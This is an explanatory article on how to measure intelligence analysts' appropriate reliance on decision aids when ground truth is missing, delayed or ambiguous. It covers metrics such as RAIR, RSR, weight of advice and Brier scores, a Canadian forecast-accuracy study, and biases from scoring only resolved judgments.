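# Measuring appropriate reliance on decision aids when intelligence judgments lack a known answer

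## What is appropriate reliance, and why does measuring it require the right answer?

Appropriate reliance on a decision aid means following the aid when it is right and keeping one's own judgment when it is wrong. The idea comes from older research on automation and on how people take advice, but recent experiments have applied it mostly to artificial intelligence (AI). In a typical study, a volunteer reads a hotel review or a loan application, an AI system recommends an answer, and the volunteer decides.

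Intelligence analysts may have to decide whether to follow a decision aid, which here means any software, from a statistical model to a language model, that gives them a recommendation, an estimate or a draft judgment. For example, an analyst might use an aid when judging from reports and images whether a country is preparing a missile test, or how likely a government is to fall within the year. Following the aid when it is wrong is overreliance, and rejecting it when it is right is underreliance. To tell these errors from appropriate reliance, an evaluator needs the ground truth, the correct answer against which to score both the analyst and the aid. In intelligence work, that answer often arrives late or in an ambiguous form, and sometimes it never arrives.

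### Trust, reliance and the test sequence

Reliance is behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and a person can have either without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer, who may distrust an adviser but still follow the advice because it seems the best option available. The customer may also trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. Measuring reliance therefore requires a record of what analysts did with the aid, which a questionnaire about trust does not provide.

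The usual way to get such a record is to have the analyst judge the case alone, see the aid's advice, and then give a final judgment, which may differ from the first. Psychologists developed this sequence, called the "judge-advisor system", to study advice between people.

The measurement depends on the first step. If the evaluator has only the advice and the final judgment, and both are "yes", the evaluator can't tell whether the analyst deferred to the aid or would have answered "yes" anyway. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) makes the general point that evaluators need judgments from both before and after the advice to separate reliance from what the person would have done unaided.

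### The measures

Two common measures need only the answers that the analyst and the aid gave. The switch fraction applies to questions with distinct answers, such as yes or no:

Switch fraction = (cases in which the analyst adopts the aid's answer) / (cases in which analyst and aid first disagree)

Weight of advice does a similar job for numerical estimates:

Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

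An analyst who first puts the chance of a coup at 40%, sees an aid's estimate of 80% and settles on 60% has moved halfway to the aid's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.5. The weight is 0 if the analyst ignores the advice and 1 if the analyst adopts it completely. It is undefined when the first estimate and the advice are the same.

Measures of reliance such as the switch fraction are descriptive. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates measures of how much people rely on an aid from the harder question of whether they should have. A switch fraction of 0.9 means that people adopted the aid's answer in 90% of the cases where they first disagreed with it, which is excellent if the aid is nearly always right in those cases and alarming if it is nearly always wrong.

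Ground truth turns the description into an assessment. When analyst and aid disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. If it is the aid, switching is correct and staying put is underreliance. If it is the analyst, staying put is correct and switching is overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues build two ratios from these outcomes, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

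RAIR = (cases in which the analyst switches to the right answer) / (cases in which the analyst was first wrong and the aid right)

RSR = (cases in which the analyst keeps the right answer) / (cases in which the analyst was first right and the aid wrong)

RAIR and RSR each run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. On yes/no questions, the underreliance rate is 1 − RAIR and the overreliance rate is 1 − RSR if the evaluator counts errors within the same groups of cases.

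RAIR and RSR both leave out cases in which the analyst and the aid agree from the start. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because three identical answers don't show whether the analyst relied on the aid, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does the same for the same reason. The exclusion is sound, but it means that neither ratio captures cases in which the aid confirms an analyst's mistake, even though the analyst may well become more confident in it.

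In the experiment that introduced these ratios, researchers recruited 200 people online to sort genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and kept the data of 199. Crowd workers had written the fakes for an earlier dataset, so the researchers knew every answer. Each participant judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with the aid's verdict. The aid was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced it.

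RAIR was 29.6% with the verdict alone and 38.9% with highlighting (p = 0.05), while RSR hardly differed, at 71.9% and 69.5%. Average trust was about 4.4 on a seven-point scale in both groups, so the trust questionnaire would not have detected the difference in behaviour.

The high RSR seems to be weaker evidence that people could recognise wrong advice than Schemmer and colleagues suggest. An RSR of 71.9% means that participants switched to wrong advice about 28% of the time, and they switched to right advice about 30% of the time. Someone who switched at random in three out of ten disagreements would have produced nearly the same numbers. The two ratios therefore mean little separately. If RAIR and RSR add up to 1, the person switches equally often whether the aid is right or wrong, and only a sum above 1 indicates some ability to tell good advice from bad. The highlighting group had a sum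 of 1.08.

Many intelligence judgments are probabilities, and scoring them takes a few further measures. The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all forecasts:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If an analyst is calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% probability occur. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. An analyst who gives every event the same probability, equal to the long-run frequency of such events, is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate. An evaluator can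 compare an analyst's Brier scores before and after the advice to see whether the aid helped, but only once the outcomes are known.

### One hundred cases, with and without the answers

In a hypothetical example, an analyst judges 100 yes/no cases with an aid. The analyst's first answer and the aid's answer are both right in 58 cases and both wrong in 8. Only the aid is right in 22 cases, and only the analyst is right at first in 12. The analyst never changes an answer that the aid agrees with.

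| First judgment and advice | Cases | Analyst switches | Analyst keeps first answer | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 58 | 0 | 58 | 58 |
| Only the aid right | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 |
| Only the analyst right | 12 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 18 | 82 | 82 |

RAIR is 15/22, or 0.68, and RSR is 9/12, or 0.75. The analyst alone would have been right in 70 cases and the aid alone in 80, while the analyst with the aid is right in 82. Researchers call this complementary performance, because the analyst and the aid together do better than either alone.

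Without the answers, an evaluator can still see that the analyst and the aid disagreed 34 times and that the analyst switched 18 times, a switch fraction of 0.53. But the same first judgments, advice and final judgments would also fit a scenario in which the analyst was right in the group of 22 and the aid in the group of 12. The analyst would then have switched to the right answer in only 3 of 12 cases, for a RAIR of 0.25, and kept the right answer in only 7 of 22, for an RSR of 0.32. Final accuracy would be 68%, lower than the 80% the analyst would have scored alone and the 70% the aid would have scored alone.

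Exchanging who was right turns every good switch into a bad one, so the new RAIR equals 1 minus the old RSR, and the new RSR equals 1 minus the old RAIR. Collecting more cases without known answers would make the estimate of the switch fraction more precise but would not resolve the ambiguity.

Knowing the aid's general record narrows the range of possible final accuracy but can still leave it wide. Suppose the evaluator learns that the aid was right in 22 of the 34 disagreements, but not in which 22. The 18 switches could then include anywhere from 6 to 18 good ones. If the user and the aid also shared 58 right answers, final accuracy lies between 64% and 88%. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which the aid is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time. Final accuracy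 can then be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, because it depends on which recommendations people follow, and the rates don't include that information.

A faulty answer key can mislead as well. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) scored 51 students' decisions about knee X-rays against two sets of answers. The aid raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when the answers were a public repository's labels. The gain shrank to 2.4 points, and was no longer statistically significant, when the answers came from a panel led by a radiologist. That second comparison used the 27 images that the panel found clear enough to classify.

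### The objection to scoring case by case

The problems described so far come from missing answers. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to the standard definition of appropriate reliance even when the evaluator has every answer.

In the first version of the example, the aid is right in 22 of the 34 disagreements. If the analyst has no indication in any individual case of who is right, the best policy is to follow the aid every time. An analyst who does so gets a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and the evaluator records 12 instances of overreliance. Case-by-case scoring thus counts the unlucky outcomes of good decisions as the analyst's errors.

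According to Guo and colleagues, this kind of scoring fails to separate two problems. A person may be wrong about how often the aid is right, or may be right about that and still choose badly given that belief and the evidence in the case. The problems have different remedies. Someone with a wrong belief needs to see the aid's accuracy on past cases, while someone who chooses badly may need better incentives, a clearer display, or an interface that makes them stop and think. Failing to separate the problems also produces contradictory diagnoses. In many experiments, the person with the aid does better than the person alone but worse than the aid alone, which suggests that people follow the aid too little. When researchers score the same data case by case, they find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people follow it too much.

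Another part of the objection is that case-by-case scoring ignores how serious a mistake is. An analyst who followed a wrong aid when the two were equally likely to be right gets the same mark as one who followed it when their own judgment was far more likely to be right, though the second mistake is surely worse.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, had already proposed separate names for the two standards. Outcome-graded reliance depends on whether the advice proved correct, and strategy-graded reliance on whether the person or the aid could be expected to do better. Guo and colleagues supply the mathematics for a strategy-graded standard. They imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the analyst's first judgment, the aid's advice and the features of the case, knows how these relate statistically to the truth, and must choose one of the two answers. The framework compares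 the real person with this ideal one in units of payoff, which for simplicity can be one point per right answer. It has these parts:

- The reliance level is the probability of choosing the aid's answer when the two answers differ. This is the switch fraction under another name.
- The rational baseline is the score from always following the analyst or always following the aid, whichever is better.
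- The rational benchmark is the expected score of the ideal decision-maker, who picks the better bet in each case. The gap between benchmark and baseline is the most that combining analyst and aid could add.
- The mis-reliant benchmark is the best score that an ideal decision-maker could reach while following the aid exactly as often as the real person did.

Two losses follow, each divided by the gap between benchmark and baseline. Reliance loss is the benchmark minus the mis-reliant benchmark, the cost of following the aid too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the mis-reliant benchmark minus the person's actual score, the cost of following it in the wrong cases. (Discrimination here concerns telling good advice from bad. It is not the discrimination of forecasts described earlier.)

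In the 100 cases, always following the aid gives a baseline score of 80. The benchmark is the upper bound used by Guo and colleagues, which generously assumes that the ideal decision-maker can tell from each case's features who is right. That gives 92, since only the 8 shared errors remain, and the gap is 12 points. The ideal decision-maker switches to the aid's answer in 22 of the 34 disagreements (65%) and the real analyst in 18 (53%), so the analyst follows the aid too rarely. If all 18 switches had been well chosen, the score would be 88, which is 4 points below the benchmark, so reliance loss is 4/12, or 0.33. The analyst actually scored 82, another 6 points lower, so discrimination loss is 6/12, or 0.5. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from switching in the wrong cases, which telling the analyst to trust the aid more would not fix.

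Guo and colleagues found a similar but more extreme pattern when they reanalyzed real data. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with an aid that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations of the aid's answers had caused overreliance. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the aid more often than the ideal rate, but this reduced their performance very little. Almost all of the loss came from accepting advice in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues also concluded that an experiment on hotel reviews could hardly have shown complementary performance, because the aid was so much better than the participants that even an ideal combination of the two barely improved on the aid alone.

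Their third reanalysis used a study in which participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be re-arrested. Some had to commit to a prediction before seeing the advice. They followed the aid at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. Asking for a first judgment therefore changes the reliance being measured. If an agency tests its analysts this way but shows them the aid's answer immediately in daily work, the test may overstate how well they use the aid on the job.

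The framework improves how we interpret results and guards against blaming analysts for bad luck. It still requires ground truth, because the reliance level is the only quantity above that can be computed without outcomes. In the exchanged version of the 100 cases, the ideal rate of switching is 12 in 34, or 35%, so the same analyst who followed the aid too rarely now follows it too often.

A strategy-graded standard does change the kind of answer the evaluator needs, because it rests on probabilities, which can be estimated from other cases whose answers are known. An evaluator might then judge an analyst's choice in an open case by asking whether the aid's record on similar cases justified relying on it. This works only if the scored cases are in fact like the unscored ones. The framework also assumes a choice between exactly two answers, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, and an analyst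 who moves from 40% to 60% after seeing the aid's estimate of 80% has chosen neither.

### How researchers measure it in practice

Researchers have not settled on one definition of appropriate reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) screened 729 results from two databases and identified 22 peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics. They sort these experiments into three views. Ten take the "traditional" view, which compares only the advice with the final decision. Ten take the "appropriateness" view of Schemmer and colleagues, which also uses the person's first judgment and focuses on cases where it disagrees with the advice. Two take a "dominance" view, which considers all combinations of first judgment, advice and final decision to determine whether the technology's influence helped or harmed.

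The choice makes a large difference to the numbers. In the first version of the 100 cases, the aid is wrong 20 times and the analyst ends up with its wrong answer in 11 of them, counting the 8 shared errors. On the traditional view that is an overreliance rate of 55%. On the appropriateness view the shared errors do not count, and the rate is 3 in 12, or 25%. The formula in the review's own appendix divides the same 3 cases by all 34 disagreements, which gives 9%. Anyone comparing overreliance across studies should look at the denominator first. (The appendix also prints weight of advice upside down, with the distance to the advice on top.)

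The results of these experiments may not apply to intelligence agencies. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, mostly crowd workers, and seven used a simulated aid. The tasks included hotel reviews, loan approvals, bird identification and mazes, but not intelligence analysis. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly tested these metrics on classification tasks with a fixed ground truth, and that aids that generate text may need different metrics.

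Ibrahim and colleagues go further and argue that the usual measures break down for language models. They list the switch fraction among the metrics that presume a known ground truth, which is too strong, since one can count switches without knowing who was right. But the count requires two answers that an evaluator can compare, and a language model may offer arguments on both sides, or a draft that is sound in one paragraph and mistaken in the next. An analyst who borrows the draft's account of a country's motives but rejects its conclusion has relied on the aid in some sense. Neither the switch fraction nor RAIR records this kind of reliance, and an answer key would have to cover the motives as well as the conclusion.

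## How many intelligence judgments ever receive a clear answer?

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, found clear outcomes for about 40% of the judgments in the reports that one Canadian intelligence unit wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. The rest included some judgments whose outcomes remained unclear and many of a kind that the researchers did not try to score. Whether a judgment is likely to receive an answer depends first on its subject.

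### What would settle a judgment

Forecasts with a date are the easiest to settle. In one of the Canadian reports, an analyst thought it "very unlikely" (a probability of 1 in 10) that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. If one of them attacks, the outcome is known that day, and otherwise it is known when the six months are up. Strictly, though, the forecast is about a decision, which a government might make and then reverse without outsiders ever hearing of it. Many forecasts have no explicit date. Another Canadian analyst thought distrust was "almost certain" to prevent a country and a group from forming a stronger alliance, and anyone scoring that forecast had to infer the deadline from the period the report covered.

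A conditional forecast says what will probably happen if a certain condition is met, so analysts can check it only if that condition comes true. The American intelligence official Abbot Smith, in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969), gives the example of estimating how other countries would respond to a particular American policy. If the United States never adopts the policy, nobody learns whether the estimate was right.

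Explanations concern the causes of past or current events, such as why a government dismissed its army chief. A memoir or an archive may settle the question decades later, but often the evidence only leads to more argument. Smith remarked that a new analysis of the forces behind the American Revolution still came out every year or so.

Assessments of intentions and hidden capabilities concern existing facts that somebody is concealing. In 2007 the American agencies judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, use this example to show that estimates are not always about the future. Capabilities usually leave physical evidence, such as a factory or a missile on a launcher, so inspectors or satellites may settle the question. Intentions are harder to confirm, because a leader may tell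 nobody or may change their mind before acting. If analysts judge that a foreign leader is in serious political trouble and nothing comes of it, they may never learn whether the trouble was real.

These types can overlap. On 18 August 1953, American agencies forecast that the Soviet Union might test a thermonuclear weapon at any time. Analysts soon confirmed that the first test had taken place on 12 August, so the subject of the forecast was already a hidden fact.

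### The Canadian count

The reports came from the Middle East and Africa Division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes strategic assessments for senior officials across the Canadian government. Alan Barnes, then the division's director, was already tracking how its forecasts turned out when he met the behavioural scientist David Mandel, who recounted this in the magazine Policy Options. Barnes had also given his analysts a set of terms for uncertainty, each with a numerical equivalent. The analysts recorded the numbers in internal versions of their reports, but readers of the finished reports saw only the words.

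Fifteen analysts sorted their own judgments into unconditional forecasts, conditional forecasts and explanations, and their manager had the final say. Mandel and Barnes counted a repeated judgment only once and asked two outside experts to determine the outcomes.

| Judgments remaining at each step | Number | Share of all judgments |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments in the reports | 3,881 | 100% |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 | 60% |
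| Those with a numeric probability | 1,943 | 50% |
| Those that also had an unambiguous outcome | 1,562 | 40% |
| Those in the final analysis | 1,514 | 39% |

Unconditional forecasts made up 59.7% of the judgments, conditional forecasts 15.0% and explanations 25.3%. Mandel and Barnes excluded the conditional forecasts and explanations. They also excluded 372 forecasts that used words such as "could" or "might", which were too imprecise to translate into numbers. They dropped another 381 because the outcome was ambiguous, usually when the forecast was loosely worded and events provided evidence on both sides. They excluded the final 48 for reasons unrelated to missing answers, 30 because teams had made them and 18 because they lacked data on matters such as difficulty.

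The 40% is therefore the share that these researchers scored, and the share that had an answer may be higher. Two thirds of the unscored judgments were conditional forecasts and explanations. Some of the conditions presumably came true, and later evidence may have confirmed some of the explanations. Some of the 372 "could" and "might" forecasts must also have had clear outcomes. If all of them did, the share with a known outcome would rise to just under 50%, though it would still be unclear what the analysts had predicted in those forecasts.

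In other ways the unit was unusually easy to score. Its analysts tried to be specific, most of their forecasts covered a year or less, and their manager cared about the results. Most importantly, they expressed their certainty in numbers, which analysts rarely do, according to *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010). *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy. Units also make different kinds of judgments, and one that spends its time on hidden weapons programmes could probably score well under 40% of them.

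Some answers are missing because nobody looked them up. Smith estimated that the American agencies had made at least 25,000 judgments in nearly twenty years of National Intelligence Estimates, their formal joint assessments, and he thought a complete tally would not be worth doing. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that four people who each checked one judgment a day could more than keep up. On a five-day week four people would fall slightly behind, but five would be enough. The work involved does not explain why so few agencies track the accuracy of their judgments.

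### How accurate the scored forecasts were

In 94% of the 1,514 forecasts, the probability was on the correct side of 0.5. The average Brier score was 0.074, which Mandel and Barnes break down as follows:

Brier score = uncertainty of the events − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The first term is the score a forecaster would get by assigning every event the same probability, the events' overall frequency. Discrimination improves on that score and miscalibration worsens it. The forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes (0.182 divided by 0.240). The best experts in Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasting explained about 20%.

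Smith had warned against celebrating results like these, guessing that the vast majority of judgments in American estimates were correct but that most were too easy to deserve credit. The Canadian data partly address this objection. Experts sorted the forecasts into easier and harder ones. On a measure of discrimination where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Mandel and Barnes calculated scores of 0.966 for the easier forecasts and 0.913 for the harder ones. But the harder forecasts were hard only relative to the rest of the unit's work. Mandel and Barnes also checked whether the excluded forecasts could explain the good results, and concluded that they could not.

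The main flaw was underconfidence, with stated probabilities on average about 8 percentage points too close to 50%. When Mandel and Barnes moved the forecasts away from 50% after the fact, for instance from 75% to 90%, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. A decision aid that merely pushed such analysts' probabilities away from 50% could therefore improve their Brier scores without adding any information about the cases, and a comparison of scores before and after the advice would make it look useful.

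High accuracy also leaves few cases for measuring RAIR, which counts only those in which the analyst was wrong at first and the aid was right. If 6% of 1,514 forecasts were on the wrong side, there were about 91 errors in almost seven years, or six per analyst. An aid would have been right in only some of them. The number of usable cases might be larger, because a manager and often other experts had already reviewed these forecasts, and the analysts' first judgments may have contained more mistakes. But RAIR requires those first judgments, and the unit's records contain the finished forecasts.

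### Why answers go missing

Vague wording can obscure either the probability or the event. In 1951 the American agencies wrote of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would invade Yugoslavia that year. Sherman Kent, a founder of modern intelligence analysis, asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates what odds they took this to mean. Their answers ranged from 1:4 to 4:1, or 20% to 80% (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018, *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*). Friedman, Baker and colleagues describe a similar case, in which military planners privately gave a plan a 30% chance of success but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were favourable.

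When a judgment's probability is unclear, an evaluator may know exactly what happened but not what the analyst predicted. Weight of advice and the Brier score both need numbers, so the evaluator can't calculate either. If the wording also doesn't show which answer the analyst favored, the evaluator can't calculate the switch fraction, RAIR or RSR without knowing whether the analyst and the aid disagreed.

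A different problem arises when it is unclear whether the predicted event happened. In an estimate on Iraq, the American agencies wrote that outside actors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence". Lehner and colleagues asked five readers what probability this implied, and their answers were fairly close, between 70% and 85% that outside actors would not be a major driver. But when they asked two experts what had happened, one said the forecast was definitely false and the other couldn't answer. An evaluator could still compute the weight of advice and the switch fraction, provided that the analyst and the aid had interpreted "major driver" in the same way, but could not compute RAIR, RSR or the Brier score.

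Secrecy rules out the same three measures, but only while it lasts. The answer exists, and a foreign government may know it. The evaluator can record every switch an analyst makes, but can't tell which switches were good until a defector, an inspection or an archive reveals the answer. Some answers may be confirmed while others never are, because finding a weapons site proves that it exists but failing to find one is little evidence that there is none.

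Judgments about distant events can take years to check, even when nobody is hiding the answer. In October 1954 the American agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have an intercontinental missile ready for series production in about 1963, or in 1960 at the earliest. The missile entered service in 1960. In 1959 they expected a first Soviet defence against ballistic missiles between 1963 and 1966, and the system around Moscow began operating in 1968. If the analysts had used a decision aid in 1959, an evaluator could have calculated RAIR and RSR once the outcome was known, but by then the agency would probably have replaced the aid and some of the analysts. Evaluators cannot calculate RAIR or RSR from such judgments for an aid in current use.

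A conditional judgment, such as how a country would respond to an invasion, can never be checked if the condition is not met. RAIR, RSR and the Brier score therefore can't be calculated for that judgment. The weight of advice still can, because it measures only how far an aid shifts an analyst's estimate.

When a warning leads to action that changes the outcome, that outcome is the wrong one to score the analyst against. Suppose an analyst first expects no attack, an aid predicts one, and a public warning would deter the attacker. If the analyst follows the aid, the warning goes out and the attack never comes. An evaluator who looks only at the outcome concludes that the analyst gave up a right answer for a wrong one, and RSR falls. If the analyst rejects the aid, no warning goes out and the attack happens. The evaluator then records underreliance, and RAIR falls.

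The same thing happens if the analyst expects the attack and the aid does not. If the analyst keeps the first judgment, the warning prevents the attack and the decision looks like underreliance. If the analyst defers to the aid, the attack happens and the decision looks like overreliance. The evaluator can calculate RAIR and RSR in these cases, but neither measures appropriate reliance, because nobody observes whether the attack would have happened without the warning.

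It is unclear how often forecasts lead governments to prevent the predicted events, because evaluators rarely know whether an analysis influenced policy. Lehner and colleagues looked at 144 forecasts from ten published documents and found "no hint" of this effect, since events happened about as often as the wording implied. This is weak evidence, because eight of the documents came from the commercial publishers Jane's and Stratfor, whose forecasts are less likely than a government's own to trigger government action. Events did happen somewhat less often than predicted, which could be due to prevention or to ordinary overconfidence. Lehner and colleagues propose a better test, which would compare forecasts that clearly affected events with forecasts that clearly did not.

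### True answers and warranted answers

A judgment is true if it matches the facts, and warranted if the evidence available at the time supported it. A judgment can be one without being the other. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's example, someone who says that the top card of a shuffled deck is unlikely to be an ace has judged the odds correctly, even if the card turns out to be an ace.

The best-known intelligence example is the American estimate of 19 September 1962 on Cuba. *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964) explains that the agencies began work on it when reports showed a steep increase in Soviet military deliveries to the island. The estimate gave the impression that the Soviet Union would probably not place nuclear missiles there, which proved false within weeks. Smith agreed that the text was laboured and the criticism largely fair. He thought it was meant to say that a deployment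 was unlikely, because it would be out of character for the Soviet leaders and probably disastrous for them, but that the government should prepare for it anyway. He supposed that even this more careful version would have counted as wrong.

If one of those analysts had rejected an aid's prediction that missiles were coming, scoring against the facts would count this as underreliance. It would be appropriate self-reliance when scored against what the September evidence warranted, if that evidence really did point away from a deployment.

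A prediction can also come true without having been warranted. In 1965 the American agencies predicted a new class of Soviet nuclear-powered submarine carrying perhaps 6 to 12 missiles with a range of about 1,000 nautical miles. A submarine with 16 launch tubes and longer-range missiles entered service in 1968, so the prediction was roughly true. But according to Smith, the agencies had based it purely on what they thought the Soviet Union needed, without hard evidence that anyone was building such a submarine. Whether the prediction was warranted depends on how much confidence such reasoning deserves.

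The answers in an answer key can be either true or warranted by the evidence. Forecasting questions provide true answers once they resolve, while experts can provide warranted ones by reviewing the original evidence without knowing the outcome. This distinction is similar to the one between outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance, which applies to the analyst's choice to follow the aid.

Warranted answers suit intelligence work because they do not depend on what happens later. Experts can say which explanation the evidence best supports, or what would probably follow from a policy that no government adopted. In principle, such answers could cover most of the 60% of judgments that the Canadian study left unscored. However, a good score against a warranted answer does not show that the aid brought the analyst closer to the facts. If an adversary has planted false evidence, the analyst and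 the aid may both match the answer key on a conclusion that is warranted but false.

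## What goes wrong when only the judgments that resolve are scored?

An evaluator who has no expert verdicts on the unresolved judgments will usually set them aside and score the rest. If the judgments that resolve were a random sample of all judgments, this would make the results less precise without pushing them in either direction. They rarely are, and the error then depends on cases that the evaluator can't score:

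True overreliance = r × (overreliance in resolved cases) + (1 − r) × (overreliance in unresolved cases)

Here r is the share of the aid's wrong advice that falls in resolved cases. The measured figure is too low if analysts follow wrong advice more readily in the unresolved cases, and too high if they follow it less readily. The more often the aid is wrong in unresolved cases, the smaller r is and the more those cases count. A difference in accuracy between resolved and unresolved cases can also mislead the evaluator directly. If the aid was right in 80% of the resolved cases but only 50% of the others, an evaluator who looked only at the resolved cases would overestimate how often analysts should follow it.

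### What determines whether a judgment resolves

Elections produce a public result on a known date, while a hidden weapons programme may never be discovered. An aid trained on public sources has probably had far more examples of elections than of secret programmes, so it is likely to be more accurate about elections. Analysts may also defer to it more on secret programmes, where they have less information of their own. Both differences would make reliance look better in the scored cases than it is overall.

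The aid's advice can affect how an analyst words a judgment. An analyst who leans one way when the aid advises the other may compromise on "could" or "might", and the judgment is then not scored. The evaluator loses a case of disagreement between analyst and aid, the only kind that RAIR and RSR count.

Judgments about the distant future are hard to score even after the date has passed. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned a study of old long-range forecasts and found the results difficult to learn from, partly because of vague wording. For example, a 1975 forecast said that a satellite system would relay data "at gigabit rates" by 2000, so the scorer has to decide what rates count. Accuracy probably also declines as forecasts look further ahead, so scoring mostly short-range judgments makes both analyst and aid look better than they are.

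Whether a judgment gets scored can depend on whether the analyst relied on the aid. If an analyst follows an aid's warning of an attack and the government acts on it, a careful evaluator excludes the case because the action may have prevented the attack. If the analyst rejects the warning, nobody acts and the case resolves normally. The scored set therefore contains too many rejected warnings.

Agencies that do not regularly score their judgments also select cases, by investigating their failures. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe how the Arab Spring led to congressional hearings in 2011, although hardly anyone had foreseen the uprisings and the agencies may have judged other events in the region well. An agency that examined its decision aid only after such failures would mostly collect cases in which the aid was wrong and an analyst followed it, so overreliance would appear close to 100%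 whatever the real rate.

### Questions that close early

A question about whether something will happen by a certain date can close early only if it happens. Suppose an aid answers "no" to 100 questions about whether events will occur this year, and 20 of the events do occur, spread evenly over the months. The aid will be right 80 times by the end of the year. But by the end of June only 10 questions have closed, all with the answer "yes", so its record is 0 out of 10 and an analyst who followed it every time appears to have made only mistakes.

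*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) documents this problem on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The data, collected in August 2024, contained 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 events. For 35 of these events, the scheduled resolution date was still in the future, so their outcomes were available only because they had resolved early. The remedy is to exclude such events until their scheduled date has passed, because similar events that did not happen can then enter the data too.

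Forecasts without a date have a similar problem. If an analyst writes that a ruler will lose power, without saying when, events can prove the analyst right but never wrong. An evaluator who has to infer the deadline should do so before looking at what happened.

Early closing can also distort forecasts. The Brier score normally rewards people for stating their true beliefs, but some forecasting websites multiply it by the share of a question's life during which the person took part. According to *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), this gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate the chance of early events. If a 100-day question closes after 10 days, someone who forecast on all 10 gets credit for full participation rather than 10%. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) reports that Metaculus forecasts were substantially inflated for events that could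 occur early, and attributes this to the appeal of being proved right soon. The evidence is observational, and the paper recommends a controlled experiment. An analyst with such incentives might reject an aid's low but sound estimate, and the evaluator would record underreliance that the scoring system had caused.

### The parallel with medical tests

Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias. A blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) can indicate prostate cancer, but doctors need a biopsy to confirm it. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA exceeds some threshold, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre. Researchers therefore have little information about how many men below the threshold have cancer.

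Sensitivity is the share of ill people who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. If doctors verify only positive test results, sensitivity comes out too high and specificity too low, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*.

An analyst's decision to reject advice is like a positive test for wrong advice, with RSR corresponding to the test's sensitivity and RAIR to its specificity. If rejected advice resolves more often than accepted advice, RSR comes out too high and RAIR too low. Rejected advice could resolve more often because of government action, as described above, or because an analyst who disputes the aid asks for more intelligence on the case.

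The bias can be large. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, the estimated sensitivity of a needle test for breast cancer fell from 97% to 86% after correction, while specificity hardly changed. The bias is also easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had verification bias that their authors had not recognised.

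Begg and Greenes devised the best-known correction. Their method takes the proportion of ill people among verified patients with a given test result and applies it to unverified patients with the same result. This works if doctors chose whom to verify based only on the test result. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out that the proportions among verified patients are biased if doctors also considered other information about the patients.

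Statisticians call the favourable condition "missing at random", which means that among cases with the same recorded features, those with a missing answer are no different on average from those with a known one. The name is confusing because the gaps may still follow a strong pattern. If the gaps are unrelated to anything, the answers are "missing completely at random" and no correction is needed. If the answer itself affects whether it is missing, as with questions that close early, the answers are "missing not at random", and reweighting the resolved cases can't be relied on to remove the bias. In the June example, no weighting of ten "yes" answers could reproduce the 80 that would turn out to be "no".

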